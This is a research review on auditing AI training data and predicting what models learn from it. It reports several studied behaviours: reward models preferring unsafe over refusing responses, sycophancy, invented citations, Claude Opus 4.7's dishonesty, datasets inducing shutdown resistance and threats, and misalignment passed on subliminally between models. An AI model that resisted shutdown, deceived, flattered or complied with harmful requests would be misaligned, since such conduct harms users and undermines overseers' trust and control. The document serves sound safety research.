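LMArena and HH-RLHF contain opposite preferences about refusals, so a developer who mixes them gives the model contradictory signals. Flippant jokes also help a response on LMArena and Reddit but hurt it on HH-RLHF.

A large effect still needs an explanation. About three quarters of Community Alignment's annotators placed themselves in the political centre or on the left, so hostility to environmentalism probably doesn't explain the 34-point penalty. Movva and colleagues read the examples and found that responses had raised sustainability where it wasn't relevant, such as when someone asked what to wear to a formal event. A model trained on this data could still learn to avoid the subject when it is relevant.

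Averages also hide disagreement between annotators. In Community Alignment, writing in paragraphs instead of bullet points lowers a response's win rate by 48 points, yet an estimated 18% of annotators prefer paragraphs.

The features explain much, but not all, of people's choices between two responses, A and B. Movva and colleagues measured this with AUC, the probability that a random pair where A won gets a higher predicted chance of A winning than a random pair where B won. Guessing gives 0.5. Predictions from the features averaged 0.67, compared with 0.77 for a reward model, which is trained to predict which response people prefer. The features achieved 93% of the reward model's improvement over guessing on LMArena, but only 30% on HH-RLHF.

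The SAE found more properties that predicted the choice than Inverse Constitutional AI, the method of Findeis and colleagues, did. When each method supplied ten properties for each of five datasets, 43 of the SAE's 50 were statistically significant, compared with 28 of Inverse Constitutional AI's 50. The test probably favours the SAE method because that method ranks its features by their regression coefficients. Of more practical use, the SAE found LMArena's preference for unsafe responses, which Inverse Constitutional AI missed.

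### Relabelling the refusals

Models sometimes refuse harmless requests, so a vote against a refusal can be reasonable. Movva and colleagues therefore read the LMArena pairs with the highest values for the refusal feature. The requests in these pairs were toxic, one response correctly refused, and the other often contained unsafe material. Annotators overwhelmingly chose the unsafe response.

The researchers swapped the chosen and rejected labels in up to 1,000 of these pairs and trained a reward model from Llama 3.2 3B on the corrected data. On the safety questions of RewardBench 2, a test of reward models, accuracy rose from 8.9% with the original labels to 46.2% with 1,000 swaps, a gain of about 37 percentage points that the paper reports as "+37%". Accuracy on the other parts of the test, including mathematics and following instructions, didn't change significantly.

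Random guessing would score 25%, so the original data had trained the reward model to prefer unsafe responses. After the correction, it still chose wrongly on more than half of the safety questions. An auditor who repeats the experiment should also test harmless requests that sound dangerous, because swapping labels in favour of refusals could train a model to prefer refusing those too.

### When features mislead

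An SAE may split one behaviour across several features. Suppose it has separate features for doctors, therapists, lawyers and financial advisers. The 19-point rise in the company's referrals to professionals might then appear as rises of 9, 6, 2 and 2 points, and the last two would fall below Jiang and colleagues' 3-point threshold. Larger SAEs also contain more repetition. When Movva and colleagues increased the number of features for Community Alignment from 32 to 128, the number with distinct, reliable labels rose only from 24 to 72.

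Feature absorption, in which a general feature stops activating on texts that a more specific feature covers, is a more serious problem. Suppose 41% of the new answers and 22% of the old ones refer the user to a professional, but the feature for referrals doesn't activate when the professional is a doctor. If 30% of the new answers and 5% of the old ones refer the user to a doctor, the feature will be active in only 11% of the new answers and 17% of the old ones. Its count would fall even though referrals had nearly doubled. A judge who checks "advises seeing a professional" on the full texts would correct this, but only if someone proposes that statement.

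Labels can also be wrong or too broad. In the test with rewritten tones, one of the top features for "imaginative" had a label about groups gathering to share stories. In the search experiments, the best match for brief responses was a feature labelled "Instructions requesting brief or concise responses", which describes the request rather than the response. The SAE ranked brief responses much less accurately than ordinary embeddings did (0.43 compared with 0.66).

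A label can pass a significance test and still be imprecise. In the study by Movva and colleagues, about 20 of the 32 features in each dataset passed the test, but the correlation between features and the judge's answers averaged only 0.33 across all features. At that correlation, a label accounts for about 11% of the variation in its feature's values. The correlation is low partly because the judge could only answer "A", "B" or "neither", but an auditor should still read pairs with low and middling feature values as well as the most extreme ones.

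An SAE can lack features for some properties. Jiang and colleagues' main SAE detected the planted Croatian texts with many emojis, but a smaller SAE with about 16,000 features failed, probably because it had no feature for Croatian. The main SAE had labels for only 61,521 of its 65,536 features, possibly because Goodfire had removed many harmful ones, which an auditor looking for hazardous advice may need.

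The comparison could miss the company's lean toward secure jobs in the same way if the SAE has a feature for career advice but none for which job the answer recommends. Movva and colleagues also note that embeddings are unlikely to capture whether an answer is correct. The texts in the 6,575 datasets that Ye and colleagues built to have surprising side effects may contain no visible sign of the behaviour they induce.

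### Comparisons with random features

Researchers often judge an SAE by how accurately it rebuilds activations and how easily people or models can label its features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested whether good scores show that an SAE has found the right features. They generated artificial activations, each combining about 20 of 3,200 known directions, and trained four types of SAE on them. When some directions were much more common than others, as in real text, all four reconstructed the activations fairly well, explaining 71% of the variance. Yet three recovered only 7–9% of the true directions, and the fourth 43%. Nearly all the recovered directions were among the most common.

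This is a concern for audits, which often look for rare behaviour. One of the three designs that did poorly was BatchTopK, which Movva and colleagues used and which Jiang and colleagues believe Goodfire used.

Korznikov and colleagues then compared ordinary SAEs with restricted ones on activations from real language models. In the best of these baselines, each feature's direction had to stay close to its random starting point.

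| Measure | Ordinary SAE | Restricted SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| How well labels predict when features activate | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Identifying a concept from one feature | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing one fact without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The number of features may be part of the explanation, since some of more than 70,000 features will match almost any concept by chance. But "close" allowed a direction to turn by up to 37 degrees, so the restricted SAE could still learn a good deal. When the directions were fixed, the explained variance fell to 0.58. Korznikov and colleagues criticize how researchers evaluate SAEs, but don't conclude that SAEs are useless.

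Other work supports the criticism. In *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), the SAEs with lower reconstruction error were far worse at detecting machine-written text. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) warns that an SAE can function well even if its features aren't reproducible. Movva and colleagues found that features were more stable in their much smaller SAEs, and a feature from one training run generally had a close match in another.

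An auditor can use a feature that isn't one of the model's true units, provided it leads to a statement that a judge and human readers can confirm. The results with random features matter more when a comparison finds nothing, because an SAE with excellent scores may still lack the relevant feature. To test what a particular SAE can detect, the auditor can make a known change to a copy of the reference dataset, such as adding recommendations of the secure job to 5% of the career answers, and check whether the change shows up in the comparison.

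## When have dataset statistics predicted what a model learned?

A comparison can show that a dataset favours secure jobs without showing that a model trained on it will do the same. Some researchers have calculated a statistic from the data, trained a model and checked whether the model changed as expected. Others have started from a trained model's odd behaviour and searched its data for a pattern that could have caused it. Explanations found afterwards deserve more suspicion, because a large dataset contains so many patterns that one will usually fit.

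### Predicting the effect of preference training

Bhalla and colleagues ran the fullest test of prediction. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on the 2.15 million SFT examples in Dolci, the post-training data for Olmo 3. They then used Dolci's roughly 260,000 preference pairs to predict how further training on those pairs would change the model.

Their statistic is built on SAE features. Because an SAE may split one behaviour across many features, they grouped features that tend to occur in the same texts, which gave 814 feature clusters. A feature counts as active in a response if it fires on more than 1% of the tokens. For each preference pair and each feature cluster,

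score = (features active in the chosen response − features active in the rejected response) / (features in the cluster)

Suppose a cluster contains ten features for refusal wording. If two are active in the chosen response and seven in the rejected one, the score is (2 − 7)/10 = −0.5.

The next step sorts the pairs into 512 groups by which features occur in either response, ignoring which response was chosen. Grouping the pairs by their scores instead would have produced groups with strong preferences by construction. With this method, a group of violent requests can include pairs where the refusal won and pairs where it lost, and the average score reveals which outcome was more common. The effect for a group is

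effect = average score in the group − average score in the rest of the dataset

If refusal wording averages −0.20 among the violent requests and +0.02 elsewhere, the effect is the difference, −0.22. Training on these pairs should make the model refuse violent requests less often.

There are about 417,000 combinations of feature cluster and group, so some effects will be large by chance. Bhalla and colleagues therefore calculate each effect separately on the even-numbered and odd-numbered rows, and keep it only if both halves give the same sign. Pure noise would pass this filter half the time, but the ranking is stricter because it uses whichever of the two effects is smaller in magnitude. An effect of −0.25 in one half and −0.03 in the other ranks as 0.03.

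A second version of the method clusters the features that occur in prompts, selects the prompts that express a cluster most strongly, and compares their chosen-minus-rejected differences with those in the rest of the data. This can reveal a narrow pattern, such as labels that reward agreeing with the user only when the user proposes a speculative physics theory.

### How accurate the predictions were

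Bhalla and colleagues then trained the model on the preference pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO). They sampled responses to Dolci prompts from the model before and after this training and measured how much each feature cluster had changed. The predicted and actual changes agreed with an R² of 0.9 for the dataset-wide method (a correlation of about 0.95) and 0.58 for the prompt-specific one (about 0.76). The prompt-specific predictions were probably less accurate because many prompt clusters contain only about 0.1% of the data, or about 260 pairs.

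An R² of 0.9 is high, but the test was fairly easy. The prompts came from the training data, and the same SAE features supplied both the prediction and the measurement. DPO directly rewards the model for moving toward the chosen responses on these prompts, so a close match mainly shows that the training worked and that the SAE could detect its effects. It doesn't show how the model behaves on other prompts. The R² would also be the same if every change had been half as large, so a developer can't use it to predict how much a behaviour will change.

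The dataset-wide method had also found groups of pairs whose labels rewarded complying with unsafe requests. Standard safety tests were a harder test of this finding because they use different prompts, but the model still refused fewer harmful requests on them after DPO than before. In one example, the model refused and redirected the user before DPO, but afterwards it largely followed the request and added disclaimers. Refusals of harmful requests also fell in three other models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, although the largest of these was trained on Tülu 3's preference data instead of Dolci. DPO also reduced refusals of harmless requests, which a developer may well want, so the data had made the models more compliant in general.

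The prompt-specific method led to four narrower predictions, and all four behaviours increased after DPO:

- flattering users who ask about physics
- writing fan fiction with questionable content
- recognising which benchmark a question comes from
- adding links to answers on sensitive subjects (nearly all of the links were invented)

For physics and fan fiction, Bhalla and colleagues wrote new prompts based on the clusters and had GPT-5.5 rate the responses. On general tests of sycophancy, by contrast, the model's scores were already high before DPO and changed only slightly. A single rate of flattery for the whole dataset would probably not have revealed the physics problem. But these four hypotheses were among the most striking of many, so their success doesn't show what share of the method's predictions come true.

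The fan fiction example also shows the limits of auditing only one stage of training. When the researchers removed the matching examples from the preference data, DPO still increased the behaviour somewhat. They then found a much larger cluster of similar examples in the SFT data. Their explanation is that the model had already learned the behaviour from the SFT data, and that other preference pairs, perhaps ones about fan fiction in general, strengthened it.

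### Tracing a failure back to the data

Murray and colleagues worked in the opposite direction. They collected cases where Tülu 3 had responded inappropriately, such as by answering a question about language with code, and looked for the cause in its SFT data. A language model had already listed ten attributes of every training prompt and ten of every response. The search has three steps:

1. A judge picks the attribute most responsible for the failure, such as "provides extensive code examples", from a list that another judge wrote without knowing what counted as a failure.
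2. A program retrieves the 1,000 most similar response attributes from the training data.
3. The program counts which kinds of prompt produced those responses, and reports the attribute of the failing prompt with the highest count.

For the unwanted code, the answer was formal and elaborate vocabulary, with 831 matches out of 1,000. This fits the earlier finding that most uses of "elucidate" in the data come from one coding dataset. But the count has no baseline, and an attribute that occurs in 80% of all prompts would get about 800 matches even if it caused nothing. Auditors using this method should compare each count with the attribute's rate in the whole dataset.

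The LaTeX prompts that Murray and colleagues found in NuminaMath, a mathematics dataset, caused a more harmful failure. In NuminaMath, 65% of the responses use SymPy, a Python library for algebra. Tülu 3 can't run Python, so when it imitates these responses, it has to make up SymPy's output.

Comparing SymPy rates for prompts with and without LaTeX shows how a model could come to associate LaTeX with SymPy. NuminaMath supplies 6.8% of the SFT examples, and 23% of its prompts contain LaTeX, compared with 0.07% in the other mathematics datasets. If mathematics makes up 36% of the data, as Djuhera and colleagues found, then NuminaMath accounts for about 99% of the mathematics prompts with LaTeX and 15% of those without. If no other dataset uses SymPy, and NuminaMath uses it equally often with and without LaTeX, about 64% of the answers to mathematics prompts with LaTeX would use SymPy, compared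 with 10% of the answers to those without. The overall SymPy rate, about 4% of all examples, would not show this difference.

Murray and colleagues tested whether the model had learned the link between LaTeX and SymPy by adding LaTeX to mathematics problems without changing their content. Tülu 3 used SymPy 50% more often, and its accuracy fell because the SymPy results it invented were often wrong. The habit persisted after a later stage of reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers to mathematics problems.

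In another test, the researchers gave 1,500 logic questions the layout of Tülu 3's data-extraction exercises, which use headings such as "Context:" and ask for very short answers. The reformatted questions didn't ask for short answers, but Tülu 3's responses became 70% shorter on average and its accuracy dropped by 14%. Qwen2-7B, which had different training data, changed little, so it is unlikely that the new layout simply made the questions harder.

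*Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) gives a causal account of such failures. Whoever builds a dataset determines both the task and the incidental style of the examples. If every example of the task has that style, the data don't show which of the two the model should learn. A developer can separate them by adding examples that have one without the other. The paper instead identifies the style and intervenes on it during fine-tuning.

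### Changing the data to test the cause

Adding LaTeX to a prompt shows what triggers a behaviour in a trained model, but it doesn't prove that a particular part of the training data is responsible. Researchers have to change the data and train again to prove that.

Murray and colleagues linked Tülu 3's tendency to deny true facts to one of its training datasets, which has about 11,000 prompts meant to teach the model to push back against users. About 250 of these prompts ask about inventions that never happened, such as when James Watt invented the airplane, and the responses correct the false premise. Tülu 3 also learned to deny real inventions, including Benjamin Franklin's lightning rod.

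The researchers trained models with varying numbers of these denials and of correct answers about real inventions. Removing denials or adding correct answers made the models less likely to reject true facts. Every model still rejected more than 90% of false inventions, so the correction preserved the intended skill. Leaving out the rest of the 11,000 prompts also lowered the rate of wrong denials, so the invention questions were only part of the cause. An auditor who examined only those questions would have underestimated the problem.

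They ran a similar experiment on the phrase "I hope it is correct", which ends more than 100,000 responses in the data. It appears in 93% of responses to prompts with two numbered parts. Models trained without the phrase never used it, which rules out pretraining as the source. When the training data included examples with and without the phrase, how often the models used it depended on the mixture. Here the phrase's rate within one type of prompt predicted the models' behaviour well, probably because the phrase is fixed and doesn't affect the rest of the answer.

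A trait's rate across the whole dataset is a poorer guide to the size of its effect on the model. Bhalla and colleagues planted traits in Dolci, including a habit of bringing up goblins. For each trait, they rewrote the responses to 5% of the SFT prompts to include it, and replaced 5% of the preference pairs with new ones in which only the chosen response had it. After training on both, the model mentioned goblins in 50% of its responses to a set of benchmark questions. An auditor who measured the 5% correctly could have predicted that the model would mention goblins, but would have had little reason to expect them in half of its responses.

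A real difference in the data can be too small to change a model noticeably. *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026) examined whether preference data rewards replying in the user's dialect. On prompts with features of African American English, the chosen and rejected replies in the data for two OLMo 2 models used those features almost equally often. The differences were −0.006 and −0.007, with confidence intervals that included zero, so the labels barely rewarded matching the user's dialect. The researchers then added pairs that rewarded matching and retrained the smaller model. It matched users more only at the largest amount they tried.

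The evidence is strongest when researchers measure a pattern in the data and then change the data to test its effect. In the LMArena experiment, swapping the labels on unsafe pairs made a reward model safer. For the SymPy finding, Murray and colleagues changed the test questions but didn't retrain Tülu 3 without the LaTeX prompts, so the explanation is very plausible but unproven.

### Patterns too rare for a random sample

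Tülu 3 sometimes claims that Ai2, its developer, also made other companies' models. Murray and colleagues traced this to 220 prompts that teach the model who created it, out of about 940,000 in the SFT data. A random sample of 2,000 examples would contain 0.47 of them on average. The chance that it contains none is

(1 − 220/940,000)²⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

An auditor would need to sample about 12,800 examples for a 95% chance of seeing at least one question about who made Tülu 3. Even then, finding just one of these questions, correctly answered, would give no cause for concern. To see 20, the auditor would have to sample about 85,000 examples.

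Labelling every example with a judge doesn't solve the problem if the auditor looks only at the total. A judge with 99.9% specificity would wrongly mark about 940 of the other examples, more than four times the number of real ones. False positives would also outnumber the 250 denials of false inventions, which make up 0.03% of the data. A random sample of 2,000 examples would miss all of these denials about 59% of the time.

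An auditor can find such groups by calculating rates within narrow types of prompt. Suppose all 220 prompts about the model's creator fall into one cluster and every response names Ai2. The rate in that cluster is 100%, compared with almost zero elsewhere, and 220 examples are more than enough to rule out chance. The tracing method found the identity prompts this way, with 212 matches for prompts about an AI model's creator. But it started from a known failure, whereas an auditor working in advance would have to search all 25,000 prompt clusters and correct for that many tests.

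Every question about who made Tülu 3 should get the same answer, so a rate of 100% isn't a fault in itself. But if the data has few questions about who made other models, it doesn't teach the model when to answer differently. The invention questions had the same problem, and correct answers about real inventions helped to fix it. An auditor who finds a narrow type of prompt with only one kind of response should look for similar prompts that call for a different response, and report it if there are almost none.

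### Length and format as hidden causes

A model fine-tuned on harmful examples in one subject, such as insecure code or risky financial advice, may start giving harmful answers on unrelated subjects, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Some have reported that a small amount of good data quickly reverses it. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) tested how durable the reversal is.

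One experiment used 6,000 financial questions, each with a risky answer and a safe one. Researchers trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on the risky answers, then the safe ones, then the risky ones again. At intervals, they asked the model eight harmless questions 50 times each, and a judge counted the responses that were coherent but harmful. This measure of misalignment rose sharply in the first phase, fell steeply after only about 40 safe examples, and stayed low when the risky training resumed.

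Rao and colleagues then noticed that the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When they repeated the experiment with safe answers similar in length to the risky ones, the apparent immunity largely disappeared, and risky training could misalign the model again. Much of the safe advice's apparent effect therefore depended on answer length.

The evidence comes mainly from one model and one dataset, though the researchers report similar trends with medical advice. It also doesn't explain how length had its effect. Each safe example may have had more influence on training because longer answers contain more tokens to imitate. Still, comparing the average answer lengths of the two sets takes seconds, and it would have shown before training that the experiment was changing two things at once, even though the researchers had matched the questions.

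Format can matter just as much. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) changed the form of harmful training data while trying to keep its content. For example, they turned bad medical advice into Python functions that return it, and insecure code into conversations about how to write it. The share of misaligned responses fell by an average of 52.5%. A judge that checks each example for harmful advice should find the same rate in both versions, so that rate alone could not have predicted the drop. Li and colleagues base their own predictions on the model's activations instead of the text.

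If the company's new answers are 50% longer and recommend the secure job more often, a change in the trained model could come from either difference or both. Training one model on the new answers and another on the same answers cut to the old length would help separate their effects.

### Forecasts and explanations

Most published links between data and behaviour are still explanations after the fact. In *Emergence of Context Characteristics Sensitivity in Large Language Models* (2026), DPO generally made models less sensitive to superficial features of a passage they had to use, such as how many words it shared with the question. However, Llama-3.1-8B became more sensitive to shared words. The researchers attribute this to the model's preference data, in which chosen and rejected responses differed on such features. The explanation is reasonable, but they looked for it after seeing the result,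 and the pattern was less consistent on claim checking than on question answering.

Commercial developers have the same difficulty. According to Ye and colleagues, a dataset meant to teach Claude Opus 4.7 business skills also made the model less honest, which was discovered only after the model's release. Knowing the cause helped Anthropic improve the training of the next version, Opus 4.8.

Murray and colleagues also tried to predict how the habits that Tülu 3 had learned from SFT would change during DPO and reinforcement learning. They found no simple rule. Some habits grew stronger and others weaker, though they generally didn't disappear. The researchers suspected that part of this would be explained by the differences between chosen and rejected responses, which Bhalla and colleagues later measured. Nobody has yet shown that a statistic from the SFT data and one from the preference data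 can together predict the final model.

Forecasts also need to be compared with a baseline. Ye and colleagues asked GPT-5.6 Sol to predict, from the data alone, which of eight behaviours a dataset would induce. It was right in 86% of trials on 64 datasets, compared with 63% for machine-learning researchers on the same datasets. But most of the datasets induced several behaviours, and any of them counted as correct. The model named the behaviour that the dataset was built to induce in only 57% of trials, compared with 21% for the researchers and 12.5% for random guessing. When it named another behaviour, it usually chose resistance to being shut down, which 67% of the datasets induced. Always giving that answer without reading the data would have scored about 67%, slightly better than the researchers.

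The company's auditor can include a baseline in the forecast. Before training, the auditor lists 20 attributes that should become more common in the model's answers and another 20 for which the data shows no difference. After training, a judge measures all 40 in the model's answers to new questions. Suppose 14 of the 20 predicted increases occur. If only 3 of the other 20 attributes also became more common, the statistics were informative. If 12 did, the model's answers changed broadly, and the auditor would have done almost as well by choosing attributes at random.

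## Which learned traits do measures of the text miss?

An auditor could easily overlook the 220 prompts about who made Tülu 3, but anyone who found them could see what they taught. Other training data gives a model a trait that readers can't find in the text even when they know it is there. The clearest case is subliminal learning, in which a model trained on another model's output picks up a trait that has no visible connection to that output.

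### A preference passed on through numbers

In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) gave a model a system prompt (a standing instruction that precedes the conversation) telling it that it loved owls. This model, the teacher, then wrote sequences of numbers such as "285, 574, 384". The researchers discarded every answer that broke a strict format, so only numbers remained. They fine-tuned a second copy of the original model, the student, on these sequences without the system prompt. When they asked the student for its favourite animal, it named owls much more often than the original model did, and more often than a student trained on numbers from a teacher with no special instruction.

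The same thing happened with other animals, with trees, and with teachers that wrote code or worked through mathematics problems. A misaligned teacher also produced a misaligned student, even after the researchers removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. In the mathematics version, they kept only reasoning that was correct and free of visible misalignment, and the student still became misaligned.

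How strongly a trait passes on is hard to guess from the data. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) tested eight new kinds of task with 10,000 examples each, and some preference passed on in every one. Lists of names transmitted all nine animal preferences tested. Summaries transmitted a preference for whales almost perfectly but did not transmit one for giraffes.

### Attempts to find the trait in the text

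Cloud and colleagues tried to detect the traits in three ways. They prompted language models to classify the data, as an auditor would use a judge. They also put the examples in a model's prompt, without training on them, to see whether that would reveal the traits. Neither method worked reliably. The researchers also read many examples themselves and found no sign of the traits.

A developer might leave number sequences out of training data, but ordinary prose is harder to avoid. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), a teacher model with a favourite animal paraphrased existing text, and a strict filter kept only faithful paraphrases. When the text was unrelated to the animal, students trained on it still showed a stronger preference for that animal, by 19.1 percentage points for dolphins and 11.1 for eagles. When the text contradicted the preference, the increases were about the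 same, at 18.1 and 12.8 points. A keyword analysis and a second judge supported the conclusion that the meaning of the text wasn't responsible. An auditor who measured stance toward dolphins in the contradictory text would have wrongly predicted a weaker preference for them.

Preference data may have the same problem. *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* (2026) cites evidence that a model can pass on a trait just by choosing between two responses. Both responses could then come from a trusted source, and the trait would be present only in the pattern of choices.

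A two-sample test might still detect a difference, because a teacher with an owl instruction probably produces slightly different numbers from one without it. But the auditor would need a neutral set from the same teacher for comparison, and the test wouldn't show whether the difference concerned owls, misalignment or nothing important.

### Why shared weights matter

The teacher and student in these experiments usually start from the same base model. When Cloud and colleagues trained a student based on Qwen2.5 on numbers from a teacher based on GPT-4.1 nano, the student didn't pick up the teacher's preference, although a student based on GPT-4.1 nano did when trained on the same numbers. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o did pass preferences to each other, probably because both started from the same earlier model. The peer-reviewed version in *Nature*, *Language models transmit behavioural traits through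 hidden signals in data*, slightly widens the condition of a shared base model to include base models that behave alike.

A toy example shows how training on one subject can change a trait related to another. Suppose a model has only two weights, a and b. Its output for number prompts is a + b, and the strength of its preference for owls is a. The teacher is a copy of this model with a raised by 0.1, so its number output is also 0.1 higher. Training another copy, the student, to match this output raises both weights by 0.05. The student's preference for owls rises half as much as the teacher's did, even though the student was trained only on numbers.

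Now suppose a different model's number output is b − a, and its liking for owls is again a. If it starts with the same number output as the student and trains on the same data, it will match the teacher by raising b by 0.05 and lowering a by 0.05, so it will like owls less.

Cloud and colleagues proved a general result for models with the same starting weights: one small enough training step on any of the teacher's outputs moves the student toward the teacher. The core of the reasoning is short if training minimises the squared difference between outputs. Let d be the small change that turned the original model into the teacher. For a given prompt, let J be the table showing how much each output changes when each weight changes. The teacher's output then differs from the student's by about Jd, and training moves the student's weights in the direction JᵀJd. The overlap between this movement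 and the teacher's own change is

d · (JᵀJd) = ‖Jd‖²

A squared length can't be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher, whatever the prompt is about. It moves closer unless the teacher's change has no effect on the outputs in the data. If the student starts from different weights, it has a different J, and the gap between the outputs includes every other difference between the two models. The overlap can then be negative, as in the second toy model.

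The theorem covers a single small step, whereas real fine-tuning takes many steps on sampled text. It also assumes that the teacher's weights have changed, but in the owl experiment only the teacher's prompt had. It therefore helps explain the effect but doesn't predict its size. Other evidence also suggests that the weights matter. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* reports that adding random noise to the weights of both teacher and student multiplied the transfer by 2.7 in a Gemma model and 1.8 in a Llama model.

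### One dataset, two outcomes

An auditor can calculate various statistics from the owl numbers, such as their compression ratio, the frequency of each digit or the share that a judge finds suspicious. Each statistic is the same whichever model later trains on the numbers, so any forecast based on it alone must be the same for GPT-4.1 nano and Qwen2.5. Since one model takes on the preference and the other doesn't, the forecast is wrong for one of them. This is true of every statistic that depends only on the text.

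A text statistic could still predict well for most datasets or most models, and the text may still contain some signal. For a single model and training procedure, the outcome depends on the text and any randomness in training. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) found that the random seed used to generate the numbers mattered much more than the seed used in training. Some samples from the same teacher therefore transmit a preference better than others, but finding the difference between those samples may require the model that will train on them.

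The training method may also matter. As its title indicates, the same paper attributes subliminal learning to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. If that is right, a dataset could pass a trait to a model under LoRA but not under full fine-tuning, so an auditor would need to know the training method as well as the model.

A record of where the data came from can help identify traits that measures of the text miss. The company with 20,000 advice answers should find out which model wrote them, what its system prompt contained, and whether it shares a base model with the model to be trained. If the system prompt called for caution, the answers about recipes and holidays might pass on some of that caution, and a count of career recommendations would not include those answers. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* suggests testing the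 model that wrote the data for unwanted traits. Using a model with a different base to write the data should reduce the risk, although the paper calls the evidence on transfer between different models mixed.

### When the visible attribute isn't the trait

People can see what is unusual about the text in some datasets but wouldn't guess its effect on a model. Ye and colleagues cite two examples from earlier research. Training on insecure code made models broadly misaligned, and training on outdated bird names led a model to act as if it were in the nineteenth century. Even if a judge labeled every outdated name correctly, the auditor would have little reason to test which year the model treats as the present.

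In the original data for the insecure-code experiment, the assistant added security flaws that the user hadn't requested, without disclosing them. In the control data, users asked for insecure code for teaching purposes. According to *emergent misalignment and emergent alignment*, this change removed the broad misalignment completely. The rate of insecure code is the same in both datasets, so it can't explain why only one of them causes broad misalignment. The attribute "adds a flaw the user didn't ask for and doesn't disclose it" would separate them, and a judge could probably detect it in the text, but an auditor would have to know to measure it.

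The dishonesty of Claude Opus 4.7 is harder to assess. Ye and colleagues trace it to a dataset for teaching business skills, but Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 attributes it to training that focused on business skills and on resisting adversarial agents. The *System Card* refers to "training environments" instead of a dataset. These may have been simulated tasks in which the model learned by trial and error. If so, an auditor may have had no fixed set of answers to read beforehand.

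Anthropic removed this training for Opus 4.8, and the model lost some skill as a result. In Vending-Bench 2, a simulation in which a model runs a vending-machine business for a year starting with $500, Opus 4.7 finished with $10,937 at its highest effort setting and Opus 4.8 with $2,992. Opus 4.8 didn't show Opus 4.7's misconduct there, but it fell for scams more often and negotiated worse deals. The training had taught the unwanted trait along with the skill, so measuring only how well its examples taught negotiation would have missed that trait.

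### Can people predict side effects by reading the data?

Until recently, researchers knew of only a few dozen datasets with surprising side effects, too few to test how well anyone could predict those effects. Ye and colleagues at Transluce and the University of California, Berkeley, used an automated search to collect 6,575. Each contains about 150 questions and answers and increases one of eight target behaviours in a small model, Qwen3-1.7B. The behaviours include resisting shutdown, threatening the user, acting distressed and preferring academic careers. One dataset consists of everyday questions unrelated to distress, and a judge found it as natural as real post-training data. After training on it, the model responded to criticism by apologising repeatedly.

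In the study, 25 machine-learning researchers each read nine datasets and chose which of the eight behaviours each dataset would induce. One dataset was an attention check that openly displayed its behaviour. Four researchers failed the check, leaving 21 people and 168 predictions. They saw ten examples by default, opened more in 35% of trials and took a median of 2.6 minutes.

The 168 predictions were right 63% of the time, a little better than the 50% expected from guessing (the 95% confidence interval is about 56% to 70% if the predictions are treated as independent). GPT-5.6 Sol did better even when only the behaviour that each dataset was built to induce counted as correct (57%, compared with 21%), so it found clues that most people missed. Larger models weren't always better at the task.

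People did worst on the datasets that looked most ordinary, which are the ones a developer would be most likely to accept. Ye and colleagues grouped the datasets by how many of three language models had failed to identify the target behaviour. People scored 24 points above chance where all three models had succeeded and 5 points above where all three had failed. Among datasets equally hard for the models, people scored 22 points above chance on the least natural and 7 points above on the most natural.

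The readers were more accurate when they reported more confidence, so they had some sense of when they were guessing. An auditor who reads samples should record a confidence level with each prediction, and give little weight to it when an unsure reader raises no warning.

The test was harder than many real audits because the collection was selected for surprising effects, but easier in that the readers knew the answer was one of eight behaviours. In a separate test, a language model could name any four side effects, and a judge found no match with the target for 19% of the collection. This figure is somewhat too high, because the model may have named another behaviour that the dataset did induce.

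### How much depends on the model

Ye and colleagues trained five more models (two small Llama 3.2 models and three larger Qwen3 models) on every dataset. For 72% of the datasets, the target behaviour rose significantly in all five. In total, 82% of the datasets affected Qwen3-14B, which is about eight times the size of the original model. Much of the side effect therefore comes from the data, and an auditor can reasonably hope to predict it without knowing the exact model.

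This result also limits how much error a text-only forecast cannot avoid on this collection. Suppose a perfectly informed forecaster has to give one answer per dataset for all five models. It makes no mistakes on the 72% of datasets where all five models agree. On each of the others, it can choose the answer that fits most of the models, so it is wrong for at most two of the five. Its errors therefore make up at most 0.28 × 2/5, or about 11%, of all combinations of dataset and model.

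Datasets whose effects were least visible in the text were less likely to affect every model. When all three language models had identified the target behaviour from the text, 84% of datasets affected all five other models, compared with 53% when all three had missed it. The share also varied by behaviour. Of the datasets that induced a nineteenth-century persona, 85% affected every model, compared with 55% of those that encouraged drunk driving.

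Transfer may be less common in general than these figures suggest. The collection contains only datasets that had already worked on one model, and all six models belong to two families. Any statistically significant effect counted, however small. Some datasets didn't reproduce their side effect when the researchers trained the same model on them again, so no forecast can be consistently right about those.

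In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied a wider range of models, fine-tuning 17 on 32 datasets and measuring 16 failure modes, including deception, sycophancy and excessive refusal. The datasets included harmless data, data written to show a particular fault, and real post-training data with varying amounts of faulty material. They counted a failure mode as having emerged if it increased significantly and by more than it normally would after harmless training.

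They then calculated how much of the variation in these outcomes each factor could explain:

| Factor | Share of the variation |
|---|---|
| Which failure mode | 8% |
| Which dataset, for a given failure mode | 33% |
| Which model, for a given failure mode | 19% |
| Particular combinations of model and dataset, plus noise | 40% |

Someone who knew everything about the dataset but nothing about the model could explain at most 41% of the variation (8% + 33%). The dataset is the largest single factor, but most of the variation would remain unexplained. Some of the last 40% is measurement noise, so the true share due to combinations of model and dataset is smaller. These figures are compatible with the 72% because Chen and colleagues included many combinations in which nothing happened, and a text-only measure has to predict those as well.

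### Models that read a whole dataset

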